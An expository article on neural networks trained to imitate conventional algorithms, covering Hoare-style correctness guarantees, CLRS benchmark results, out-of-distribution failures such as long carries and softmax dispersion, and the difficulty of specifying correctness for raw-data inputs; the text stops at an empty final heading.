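# Why a neural network that imitates an algorithm needs guarantees on unseen inputs before it replaces conventional software

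## What a program promises and how a network imitates it

In neural algorithmic reasoning, a field of machine learning, researchers train neural networks to carry out known algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route across a road map. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs are close to the correct ones. An emulator is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing algorithm, and sometimes its intermediate steps. The reference algorithm is the conventional program that the emulator copies and might one day replace.

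An emulator may run faster than its reference algorithm, or accept messy data that the algorithm cannot read. But it comes with no assurance about its output on untested inputs unless somebody provides that separately.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for what a program guarantees. P{Q}R means that if statement P is true before program Q starts, then statement R will be true when Q finishes. P, the precondition, is what the program assumes about its input, and R, the postcondition, is what it guarantees about its output.

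Veličković and Blundell (2021) use sorting as their example in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. The precondition might be that the input is a finite list of integers, held in memory that the program can modify. The postcondition is that the same memory afterwards holds the same integers in ascending order. The integers must be the same because a program that overwrote every entry with zero would also leave a list in ascending order. The promise applies whatever the list's length or origin, so it covers three numbers or three million, whether they arrive shuffled, reversed or full of duplicates.

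Other programs can rely on a guarantee of this kind. Binary search, for example, finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half where the number cannot be. Its precondition, that the list is sorted, is the postcondition of a sorting program, so it can safely run on that program's output. In general, Hoare's rule of composition lets us infer P{Q₁; Q₂}R from P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R, without re-examining the two programs as a whole. Blundell made the same point to VentureBeat, saying that algorithms can be strung together because each one is guaranteed to produce only a certain kind of output.

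When a program breaks its promise even slightly, other programs that rely on its output can go badly wrong. Suppose a faulty sorter returns 1, 9, 3, 5, 7, with only the 9 out of place. A correct binary search for 9 checks the middle entry, finds 3, discards the left half and reports that the list contains no 9.

Hoare also stated that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. An emulator could therefore replace its reference algorithm without changes to the surrounding software if it met the same postcondition under the same precondition.

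Conventional software often falls short of this ideal too. P{Q}R does not guarantee that the program finishes, and a proof of it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Hoare observed that most programmers try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. But if a codebase uses a textbook algorithm without a written proof, somebody could usually write one by following the reasoning that produced the algorithm. A network's weights come from an optimisation procedure, which supplies no such reasoning.

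### Encoder, processor and decoder

Veličković and Blundell proposed a design in which a network learns an algorithm on clean, artificial problems and then applies it to raw data. Their example is finding the fastest route through live traffic. The network imitates Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which needs a map with a single travel time for each road, but the real input is a noisy, changing stream of traffic readings.

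The design has three parts. An encoder f turns the input into long lists of numbers, a processor P transforms those lists in imitation of the algorithm's steps, and a decoder g turns the result into an answer. Researchers first generate synthetic maps x̄, run the reference algorithm A on each of them, and train all three parts together so that

g(P(f(x̄))) ≈ A(x̄).

They then replace f and g with a new encoder that reads raw traffic data and a new decoder that writes out usable routes. They train these new parts on real examples and freeze the weights of P to preserve whatever it has learned of the algorithm. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still describes encoder, processor and decoder as a common framework for the field.

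The processor is usually a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for every node of a graph and updates it with messages from neighbouring nodes. Veličković explains the choice in a 2023 essay, The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, by comparison with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, another method for shortest paths. Bellman–Ford stores for every junction u an estimate d(u) of the travel time from the start. In each round it looks at every road into u from a neighbour v, which takes time w(v,u), and updates

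d(u) ← min( d(u), min over v of [ d(v) + w(v,u) ] ).

A graph neural network can follow this pattern closely. The message from v to u corresponds to d(v) + w(v,u), and the rule for combining messages corresponds to the minimum. Because the network reuses the same processor in every round, it can run for more rounds on larger maps than those it was trained on. The hope is that a network that has learned the rule for one round can repeat it for as many rounds as the problem requires.

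Training often covers the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In the usual setup, described by Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, the reference algorithm runs on each training example and records its internal state at every step. These records are called hints. For insertion sort, they include the position of the number being inserted and pointers that give the current order of the list. The training objective sums the errors in the final output and the predicted hints. During training the processor can receive the correct hints at each step, but in use it has to continue from its own predictions. But hints do not force the network to follow the algorithm, and the standard insertion-sort emulator that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined made little use of them.

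Two features of the design bear on what anyone can promise about it. One is the sign ≈ in the training condition. Researchers establish it on maps from a particular random generator, the benchmark distribution, and it says nothing definite about an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that the generator would never or very rarely produce. The other is the change of encoder. Freezing P fixes its weights, but the new encoder may hand it lists of numbers unlike any that the old one produced, so even a processor that imitated Dijkstra perfectly on synthetic maps would now be working on unfamiliar material. (Veličković's later essay treats freezing as optional. If P goes on learning, its imitation of the algorithm may drift as well.)

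Veličković and Blundell write that, even for sorting, a network cannot offer the guarantee that an ordinary algorithm gives. Researchers can show that it works on certain lists, including some longer than those in training, but nothing ensures that it will work at every length, or even on every list of one given length. A list of sixteen different numbers has about 21 trillion possible orderings, and a test set contains a tiny sample of them. Five years later, in the position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, He, Nerem and colleagues (2026) still found few guarantees about correctness, generalisation or how such systems fail.

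### Other kinds of emulator

He and his colleagues use the term neural algorithmic reasoning only for networks that carry out a procedure by their own internal computation, without calling an external algorithm. The question of guarantees also applies to emulators that engineers build with no interest in reasoning itself.

- A network can compress a lookup table, so that a modest set of weights approximates a store of precomputed answers too large for the device that needs it.
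- A surrogate can stand in for a solver inside a larger program: in a physics simulation it may compute each time step, and *Turaco* (2023) mentions one that replaced an optimisation solver in a compiler.
- A learned component can take over part of a database, such as the index that locates a record on disk.
- A language model can carry out an algorithm step by step in text, and its reliability varies a great deal with the set-up.

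Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested that last kind in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 models explicit arithmetic procedures, and average accuracy fell from 63 per cent at 5 steps to 20 per cent at 95. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which a model worked through MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, over 196 dependent tool calls. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) uses a mixed design, in which the model chooses only the next action and an exact program applies it. This is still a closed loop, where the model's outputs help determine its later inputs, so a wrong choice changes all the inputs that follow.

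The surrogate literature is unusually explicit about what engineers ask of an emulator. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, define the ideal surrogate s of a program p as one that gives the same output on all inputs: for every x, s(x) = p(x). That would satisfy Hoare's condition for a replacement. They then built a surrogate for a processor simulator of about 10,000 lines, which predicts how long short sequences of machine instructions take to run. The specification they actually used was to make the surrogate as fast as possible while keeping its average relative error, over a dataset D of instruction sequences, at or below 10 per cent:

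E over x in D of [ |s(x) − p(x)| / p(x) ] ≤ 0.10.

The requirement now has to hold only on average over D, instead of for every x. The surrogate met the target, with an average error of 9.1 per cent, and handled 2,820 sequences a second against the simulator's 1,742. But that average could mean that every prediction was off by 9.1 per cent, or that nine in ten were exact and the tenth was off by 91 per cent. The difference may not matter much here, because the simulator's own predictions were off by 25.0 per cent on average against a real processor, and the surrogate's by 27.1 per cent. Anyone writing a program that relied on each individual answer would need to know which case applied.

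### Silent failure

Python's built-in sort stops with an error message when given a list that mixes numbers and words. The list breaks the sort's precondition, and the person running the program knows from the error that there is no answer. A sorting emulator that receives a list longer than any in its training may return a list of the right length with two entries in the wrong order. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no error, crash or warning.

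Ordinary code can fail silently too. Hoare considered a toy machine that can represent only the numbers 0 to 3. When asked for 3 + 1, it might abandon the program, return 3 because that is its largest number, or wrap around and return 0. Only abandoning the program makes the problem visible, and Hoare preferred that a machine issue a warning when it has to give up a calculation. With conventional code, a programmer can make a failure visible by checking for the bad case and stopping the program when it occurs.

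A plain neural network has no natural place for such a test. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* argued that networks would take over much of what programmers write by hand, and it listed constant running time as one of their advantages. Every pass through a typical network takes the same number of operations, with almost no risk of an infinite loop. But the network also performs those operations on inputs it cannot handle, and it still returns an answer. Karpathy warned that networks can "silently fail", for example by absorbing biases from their training data.

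Some emulator failures are easy to detect. When a language model in Panda and colleagues' tests gave no answer in the required format, the scoring program recorded a blank, and a real application could do the same. This check would miss a wrong number in the right format. The network's confidence scores don't help much either. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* that such scores are often badly calibrated, so a high score does not certify that an answer is correct.

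### Three forms of guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement about an emulator's output. Guarantees differ in what they cover. Suppose, for example, that a company has trained a network to plan routes by imitating Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm's precondition is that no road has a negative travel time, and its postcondition is that no route from start to destination is faster than the one it returns.

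The company might prove a guarantee for every input in a stated set. For example, on any map of up to 1,000 junctions, with travel times between one minute and one hour, the planner's route takes at most 5 per cent longer than the fastest. This guarantee has the same form as Hoare's P{Q}R, with a narrower precondition and a weaker postcondition than the original, and it holds before the planner has answered any requests. Its usefulness depends on both the precondition and the postcondition. Blundell gives the example of a network guaranteed to produce an output between zero and one, which is true for every input but of little use to a driver.

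Alternatively, the company might guarantee each answer that passes a check. A short conventional program can confirm that the proposed route begins and ends in the right places and uses only roads that exist. Any route that passes has those properties, however the network found it and however strange the request. Kong and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is measured over a whole distribution of inputs, from certification, which applies to a single output. They point out that even 99.9 per cent accuracy doesn't establish that a particular answer is correct. The guarantee covers only what the check examines, so a route could pass and still be an hour too long. To rule that out, the checker generally needs a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer. The company also needs a fallback, meaning exact code that takes over when the check rejects a route.

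The company might instead promise that, for a request drawn at random from the same source as last month's, the route will be within 5 per cent of the fastest at least 99 times in 100. This is often the easiest guarantee to obtain, because it can rest on a sample of past requests. It doesn't identify which requests will miss that margin, and it no longer applies if the source changes, as it might when a bridge closes and traffic moves onto quiet roads. He and colleagues urge their field to state which guarantees each method seeks, and their own scale runs from no guarantee, through probabilistic guarantees, to certificates.

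The differences grow when the planner feeds another program, such as a delivery scheduler. Hoare's rule of composition applies directly to a guarantee over a set of inputs, provided that every map the planner receives is in the set. It applies equally well to a checked answer if the check covers what the scheduler assumes. Probabilistic guarantees weaken as components are chained. Ten components in a row, each wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, may together be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. That figure holds only if each component's 1 per cent limit applies to the inputs it receives in the chain, which come from the previous component rather than from the source on which the company measured it.

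## How trained emulators depart from the algorithm outside the benchmark

Researchers usually compare emulators on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. The best average score rose from 51 per cent in 2022 to about 97 per cent in 2026. These scores come from tests on one kind of random input, and an emulator that does well on that kind can still fail badly on others.

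### The CLRS benchmark

In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) started with 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook and kept thirty. These include four sorting methods, binary search, string matching and a dozen graph algorithms. They left out tasks whose answer is a number, because networks represent numbers in different ways, which would make scores hard to compare. In a shortest-path task, the network therefore has to identify which roads lie on the fastest routes, not how long those routes take. Most answers are pointers between the nodes of a graph. In sorting, for example, each list entry is a node, and the network has to point from each entry to the one before it in sorted order.

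A program generates the inputs at random. It draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and most of its graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible link has the same chance of being present. For each algorithm, the standard training set holds 1,000 inputs of 16 nodes. During training, developers use another 32 inputs of that size for validation, to decide which version of the network to keep. The final test normally uses 32 inputs of 64 nodes.

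Veličković and colleagues call this test out-of-distribution because its inputs are four times larger than those in training. The inputs otherwise come from the same random process, and a real road map would differ much more from the training data. Even this change in size lowered the first emulators' accuracy. One standard graph neural network scored over 90 per cent on nearly every algorithm at 16 nodes, but at 64 nodes it averaged 45 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the sorting tasks. The best of the five networks in the original paper averaged 51 per cent.

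### Correct nodes and correct answers

The benchmark's metric, micro-F1, pools the predictions from all the test inputs. When the model predicts exactly one pointer per node, micro-F1 equals the share of pointers that are right. But a user usually needs the whole answer to be right. In a shortest-path task, each node points to the previous node on its shortest route from the start, and the user recovers a route by following the pointers back from the destination. One wrong pointer can spoil the route to that node and to every node whose route passes through it.

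Suppose an emulator predicts 98 per cent of pointers correctly on graphs of 64 nodes, an average of 1.28 wrong pointers per graph. If the errors are all concentrated in a few graphs, as many as 98 per cent of the graphs could be entirely right. If each pointer is wrong independently of the others, about 27 per cent of the graphs (0.98⁶⁴) will be entirely right. The errors could also be spread so that every graph contains at least one, in which case none would be entirely right.

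In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) measured both scores. They trained a network on graphs of 16 nodes with four links per node and tested it on 1,000 graphs of 32 nodes with eight links per node.

| Algorithm | Average score per node (%) | Graphs entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 99.5 | 84.9 |
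| Strongly connected components | 94.5 | 65.6 |
| Topological sort | 94.3 | 54.1 |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 87.0 | 6.7 |
| Depth-first search | 74.6 | 0.1 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of nine algorithms | 84.8 | 45.2 |

The Bellman–Ford result is close to what independent errors would give. For topological sort, independent errors would have left only 15 per cent of the graphs entirely right, so the errors must have clustered in some graphs. Readers could not have inferred this clustering from the score per node. Floyd–Warshall needs an answer for every pair of nodes, about a thousand per graph, and the network did not get them all right for any graph.

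### Three criticisms of the benchmark

Mahdavi and colleagues found that part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark numbers its nodes. Each node has a position between 0 and 1, which some algorithms use to decide which node to visit first. These positions are 1/16 apart in a 16-node graph and 1/64 apart in a 64-node graph. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed when the researchers gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. This graph was the same size and kind as the ones the network had handled, but its positions ran only from 0 to 0.25.

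In tests at 64 nodes, training with randomly spaced positions raised the score for finding a maximum subarray from 27 to 48 per cent, but raised the score for depth-first search only from 25 to 32 per cent.

Their second complaint is that the random graphs are too similar. In a large Erdős–Rényi graph, nearly every node has close to the average number of links, so unusual structures are rare. This similarity affects the test as well as the training. Mahdavi and colleagues built an emulator that scored 98 per cent at finding bridges, which are links whose removal splits a connected part of a graph in two. In the benchmark's graphs, most bridges lie on simple chains that stick out from a dense cluster.

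The researchers then generated 1,000 pairs of graphs, each made of two dense communities. In the first graph of each pair, a single link joined the communities, so that link was a bridge. The second graph had the same link and another between the communities, so neither was a bridge. Random guessing would classify the original link correctly in both graphs 25 per cent of the time. The emulator did so in 7 of the 1,000 pairs.

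The third criticism is that validation scores may not show which network will do better on larger inputs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that several networks trained to find the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices all scored 99.5 per cent at 16 nodes, but on the larger test some scored about 60 per cent and others about 80. In image recognition, by contrast, a model that does better on familiar pictures usually does better on unfamiliar ones too, so developers can use validation scores to choose between models.

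### Longer computations

Larger inputs usually need more rounds of processing. A small error in the network's stored numbers after one round carries into the next and can grow.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured this departure for depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before turning back. The network identifies each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it, by scoring the candidates and picking the highest. At depths that occurred in training, the correct parent outscored the next-best candidate by about 15 points. At greater depths, the margin shrank to between 4.4 and −0.6, and the network picked the wrong parent wherever the margin was negative.

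The official test can miss this kind of failure because the longest of the fastest routes in its Bellman–Ford graphs has only 4 to 7 roads. Mohsenvand tried Bellman–Ford emulators on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of them 63 roads from the start. The emulators had to name each town's parent, which is the town before it on the fastest route. Three copies that differed only in the random choices made during training peaked at 54, 62 and 89 per cent correct, then got worse with extra rounds. After 71 rounds, they named 23, 11 and 55 per cent of the parents correctly.

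A second design discards its stored numbers after each round and rebuilds its state from yes-or-no comparisons. It identified all 250 parents correctly, but it added up route lengths with a fixed rule supplied by the designer rather than a learned one.

Training on the intermediate steps doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) trained a network on depth-first search with these steps as hints. It scored 100 per cent at 64 nodes but 26 per cent on random graphs of 160 nodes. A version without hints scored 75 per cent at 64 nodes and 61 per cent at 160. The version with hints also had fewer layers, so hints may not explain the whole difference, but its perfect score at 64 nodes did not indicate how poorly it would perform at 160.

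### Numbers outside the trained range

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) examined how graph neural networks represent their inputs internally and found two failures, one of which is an inability to handle values outside the training range. Training fits the network's function only where there are examples. Bellman–Ford adds and compares travel times the same way whether they are fractions of an hour or thousands of seconds, but an emulator trained on numbers between 0 and 1 has had no examples of how to treat 3,600.

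*SSA* (2025) describes how this can happen in networks that use attention. An attention layer gives each item i a score sᵢ, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, usually with the softmax formula:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

The layer then averages the items using these weights. An item that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight. A number much larger than any in training can produce a gap this large, and the other items in the list then have almost no effect on the average.

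Emulators can fail even when the numbers aren't extreme. Mohsenvand changed the numbers in Bellman–Ford problems without changing the result of any relevant comparison, so the correct answers stayed the same. An emulator that works with the numbers directly still changed as many as 636 of its 2,048 answers.

### Close values and crowded inputs

The other failure that Mirjanić and colleagues identified is loss of resolution, where the network cannot tell similar values apart. Small inputs rarely test this. If items have random priorities between 0 and 1, the top two differ by about 0.06 on average when there are 16 items, but by only about 0.00024 when there are 4,096.

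Mohsenvand trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, where each item also belonged to one of ten classes. The networks learned to score items by priority, but they also gave each class a small fixed bonus or penalty, which differed between classes by 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. This made no noticeable difference with 16 items. With 4,096 items, the differences between classes were often larger than the gap in priority between the top items, and the highest-scoring item was the correct one in only 36 per cent of sets.

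Attention can also fail when the scores are good enough, because softmax gives some weight to every item. Suppose the right item scores 5 points more than each of its n − 1 rivals. Its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻⁵).

If the right item scores 5 points above each of the others, which all score the same, softmax attention gives it 91 per cent of the weight among 16 items, 70 per cent among 64 and 3.5 per cent among 4,096. With 4,096 items, the layer's output is therefore mostly an average of wrong items. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dispersion is unavoidable when a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, attends to ever more items drawn from a finite set of possible values.

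Mohsenvand separated this effect from loss of resolution with a network that compared priorities exactly but combined the results softly. It was right on 42 per cent of sets of 4,096 items. With the same weights and a hard count in place of the soft one, it was right on at least 99.96 per cent, so the soft count caused nearly all the errors. Mirjanić and colleagues proposed softmax as a remedy for close values, and it improved many benchmark scores, but it risks dispersion on larger inputs.

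### Shortcuts that fit typical inputs

A network may also learn a different rule that happens to agree with the algorithm on its training examples. Breadth-first search and depth-first search visit nodes in different orders, but Mahdavi and colleagues point out that both give the same final pointers on a tree, a graph without loops. If a network is trained only on trees, its examples therefore cannot distinguish the algorithm it is meant to learn from the other one.

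Mylonas and Spyropoulos found signs of a shortcut in the standard insertion-sort emulator. They decoded its internal state after each step as if the computation had finished. For half of their 64 test lists, each with 16 entries, the state after step 4 already gave a fully sorted list. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14, so the network was not following that algorithm.

These results undermine the argument for expecting the network to work on longer lists, which was that it had learned insertion sort's repeatable step. Its use of the other method would not matter to a user if that method always sorted correctly.

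Cases missing from the training data can have a similar effect. One CLRS task is to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Mohsenvand traced most of one emulator's errors to groups that can be entered from outside at several nodes. Small random graphs rarely contain such groups. Adding training graphs with many of them raised the official score from 90 to 98 per cent, but the improved network still fell to 87 per cent on graphs of 128 nodes. Someone also had to recognise which case was missing. In a partly automated alternative, Mohsenvand altered small graphs one link at a time and kept those on which several trained networks disagreed. This raised the score to 97 per cent, but it could find only errors that appear in small graphs.

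### The Neural GPU and the long carry

The Neural GPU, a neural network, was an early attempt to learn arithmetic from examples. It applies the same local operations repeatedly across a row of digits, with more repetitions for longer rows. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits and found no errors in tests with numbers of up to 2,000 digits, so it seemed to have learned the algorithm.

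In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained networks that got more than 99 per cent of long random additions right, where a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as a failure. The networks failed much more often on numbers with a special structure, especially when a carry had to travel through many columns. Most of the networks that added decimal numbers became unreliable once a carry crossed more than about six digits.

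Consider this sum:

35,817,264 + 64,182,736 = 100,000,000.

In the units column, 4 + 6 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the tens column, 6 + 3 plus the carried 1 makes 10, so we again write 0 and carry 1. The same happens in each of the next six columns. If a network loses the carry into the last column, it adds 3 and 6, writes 9 and returns 90,000,000, which is ten million too low but doesn't look unusual.

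A carry passes through a column only when the two digits there add up to 9. If the total is smaller, the carry stops, and if it is larger, the column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the chance that a carry passes through k particular columns in a row is 10⁻ᵏ.

In the example, the carry starts in the units column and passes through seven more. Two random digits start a carry 45 per cent of the time, and in a 100-digit addition there are 93 columns where a carry could start with at least seven more to its left. The chance that a random addition contains a carry this long is therefore about

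93 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 240,000. A test of 10,000 random additions would have only a 4 per cent chance of including one. For a carry through 20 columns, a computer testing a million random additions per second would have to wait about 88,000 years on average.

Real sums are not random in this way. If a budget of 100,000,000 is split into two eight-digit amounts that don't end in zero, adding them back together always produces the seven-column carry. An accountant might do this every day to check that the parts match the total.

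Price and colleagues added long carries to the training examples, which used 20-digit numbers. The resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. They also trained the same decimal adder with 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks, and 112 for the best one. By a rough extrapolation, it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could handle 1,000 digits.

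One network made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of random 100-digit multiplications, but got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong when each digit had a long string of leading zeros. Different networks failed on different products of this kind, so combining several could remove these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

### Scores in 2026

The strongest recent networks have largely closed the gap on the official CLRS test. The best average reached 80 per cent later in 2022 and 83 per cent in 2024. Yu and colleagues then reported 96.6 per cent for FloydNet, which stores information about every pair of nodes and updates it through each possible third node. Part of the gain came from more varied training data. FloydNet averaged 90.1 per cent with the benchmark's fixed training set and 96.6 per cent with an unlimited supply of newly generated inputs. On one string-matching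 algorithm its score rose from 27 to 99 per cent, which supports Mahdavi and colleagues' complaint that the standard training set is unrepresentative. FloydNet still scored only 80 per cent on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in a list, and 83 per cent on optimal binary search trees.

Mohsenvand reports an average of 97.2 per cent for a single network trained on all thirty tasks without hints. Choosing a suitable design for each task raised the average to 98.0 per cent, but some of those choices came after the results were known. With the originally planned choices, the average was 94.8 per cent. The design based on yes-or-no comparisons got every test input right on 9 of the 12 tasks where only the order of the input numbers matters. It also got every depth-first search right when tested at 128 nodes, twice the official size.

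FloydNet also did well on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Yu and colleagues trained it on problems with up to 100 towns and tested it on problems with up to 200. The best of ten attempts was optimal 99.8 per cent of the time. On a harder set, from which they had removed most problems with several equally good answers, the figure was 92.6 per cent. Most failures were incomplete tours, which a simple program can detect.

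Some networks now generalise to much longer inputs than they saw in training. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built an insertion-sort network that converts its internal state into one of a few discrete values after every step. Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. But the same design failed even on lists of 16 when it was trained without extra supervision of the algorithm's inner loop.

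*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) notes that transformers doing arithmetic generally manage numbers only 2 to 7 times longer than those in training. The paper's own networks work more like a person with squared paper, reading one symbol, writing one symbol and moving to a neighbouring square at each step, so they never have to take in a whole number at once. After training on recordings of the schoolbook method for additions of at most 3 digits and multiplications of at most 5, they passed tests at 5,000 and 1,000 digits respectively, the longest tried.

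With the Neural GPU in mind, Papazov and colleagues tested more than random numbers. At each length they used ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made from a single repeated digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4, and required every step to be correct. The repeated-digit pairs still don't test a long carry, because every column starts its own carry if the two digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise none does. The researchers also extracted simple programs from their trained networks and proved that those programs perform the schoolbook method exactly.

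## Raw data and the missing specification

Most of the emulators described so far received inputs that their reference algorithms could read, such as lists of numbers or graphs with a value on each link. Anyone who needed a correct answer could have run the algorithm instead. The case for an emulator is stronger when the data are too messy for the algorithm to use.

### Reducing a railway to numbers

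Veličković and Blundell illustrate this with *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955), a secret report that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US Air Force. Harris and Ross wanted to estimate how much freight the railways of the western Soviet Union and its satellite states could carry, and how much would still get through after air attacks. They represented the network as a graph. Each node was an area that the railway managed as a unit, and each link had a capacity, the number of trains a day that could cross it in each direction. They calculated that up to 163,000 tons a day could travel west with the whole network available.

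Computer scientists now call this a maximum-flow problem. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the origins from the destinations, and no flow can exceed the total capacity of any cut. The largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, which is the network's bottleneck, and exact algorithms can find both. (Harris and Ross relied on a hand method devised by A. W. Boldyreff. *Determination of the Maximal Steady State Flow of Traffic*, also from 1955, calls the method "entirely empirical" and claims no generality for it.)

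The hard part was choosing the capacities, which Harris and Ross called "to a considerable extent, an art". A line's capacity depended on its gradients and curves, the condition of the locomotives, the yards and passing tracks, the skill of the staff and the weather. For a double-track line in the Soviet Union they allowed 20 to 30 trains a day. If the bottleneck consisted only of such lines, the high estimate of its capacity would be 50 per cent above the low one. They saw little point in calculating exactly from the capacities of individual lines, because nobody could obtain data accurate enough to justify it.

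Better measurements would not have solved the whole problem, because a line's capacity also depends on the railway around it. Harris and Ross described two places, A and B, joined by a direct line and by another through C. Together the lines seem able to carry 40 trains a day, 10 of them through C. If an air raid cuts the direct line, an exact maximum-flow algorithm will return 10, the correct answer for the remaining graph. But the terminals at A and B can handle 40 trains, and Harris and Ross thought that perhaps 15 to 18 could get through by way of C.

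Veličković and Blundell call this reduction of rich data to single numbers the algorithmic bottleneck. The algorithm treats every number as exact, so it may produce "a perfect solution, but in a potentially useless setup".

The same difficulty arises in route planning. Suppose one route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 23 minutes on nine days out of ten and 73 minutes on the tenth, an average of 28. A planner that stores only averages will choose the second route, even for a driver who must catch a train in 35 minutes. An engineer could write an exact algorithm that accounts for the spread in travel times, but only after realising that it matters. An emulator's encoder can pass on a long list of numbers for each road, and training on examples of good routes can adjust what those numbers represent, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of the traffic are important.

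### No formula for the right answer

This flexibility makes it harder to say what a correct output would be. We can write the postcondition for sorting in a sentence, but one for live traffic would have to connect sensor readings to the route that will turn out to be fastest, and the readings alone don't determine that route. Engineers usually have past examples with known or recommended answers, and they train the pipeline to produce outputs close to those answers.

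Suppose someone has proved that the processor performs Dijkstra's algorithm exactly, as researchers have done for some networks. To extend that guarantee to the whole pipeline using Hoare's rule of composition, we would also have to prove that the new encoder converts the sensor readings into a faithful description of the roads. We cannot prove this because we have no formal definition of "faithful".

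An exact algorithm that runs on estimated travel times has no guarantee from end to end either. But we can at least work out how errors in the estimates affect its answer. Suppose every estimate is within 10 per cent of the true travel time. Let R be the route that Dijkstra's algorithm chooses and F the route that is really fastest. R has the lowest estimated time, so

true(R) ≤ est(R) / 0.9 ≤ est(F) / 0.9 ≤ (1.1 / 0.9) × true(F).

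The chosen route therefore takes at most about 22 per cent longer than the fastest. Engineers can also compare the estimates with the times drivers later record to find which roads the system gets wrong. The numbers inside an emulator need not correspond to travel times, so engineers may have nothing to compare them with.

### Malformed inputs

A validated program checks its precondition before it runs. Four common faults show how its behaviour can differ from an emulator's.

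Suppose one road in a planner's database has no travel time. A validated program can stop and report the road, or follow a documented rule such as treating it as closed. A network needs a number in every position, so whoever prepares the data has to supply one. If they use zero, the road appears to take no time to travel, so routes will tend to use it. Some systems instead mark the missing value as NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later arithmetic. These NaNs can go unnoticed because a decoder's last step usually picks the highest-scoring node, and it may return one even when the scores are meaningless.

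Dijkstra's algorithm requires that no travel time be negative, but raw data might contain a negative time if the clocks of two roadside sensors disagree. Suppose the road from A to B takes 2 minutes, the road from A to C takes 5, and a faulty record gives −4 minutes from C to B. The algorithm settles on 2 minutes for B before it examines C, although the route through C totals 1 minute in the data. It gives no warning, so the user depends on the validator, which can find the negative time in one pass over the roads. Bellman–Ford accepts negative times and, with one extra round, can detect a loop whose total time is negative. No shortest route exists in that case, because every circuit of the loop lowers the total. An emulator trained on times between 0 and 1 will return a route in all these cases.

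The effect of a duplicate record depends on the algorithm. If the same road appears twice, the shortest route stays the same because both records give the same travel time, but a maximum-flow algorithm would count the road's capacity twice. A validated program can reject repeated identifiers while still allowing two real tracks that run side by side. In a graph neural network, the effect depends on how each node combines its messages. A maximum ignores the repeat, but a sum counts it twice and an average gives it extra weight, so an emulator that uses a sum or an average may change its answer where a shortest-path algorithm would not.

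If all the travel times arrive in seconds when the planner expects minutes, Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the right route but reports a time 60 times too large. An emulator may choose a different route, because the numbers are far outside its training range. If only one road is in seconds, both the algorithm and the emulator are likely to avoid it. A limit of three hours per road would catch a five-minute road listed as 300 minutes, but it would accept a one-minute road listed as 60 minutes. To catch every such error, the program needs the unit stored with the number.

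An engineer could put the same validator in front of an emulator that reads the same database, but not in front of one that reads raw data. An image from a traffic camera has no travel-time field to check for negative values. A validator can reject a blank or corrupted image, but it can't test the algorithm's precondition that no travel time is negative.

### The brain-vessel test

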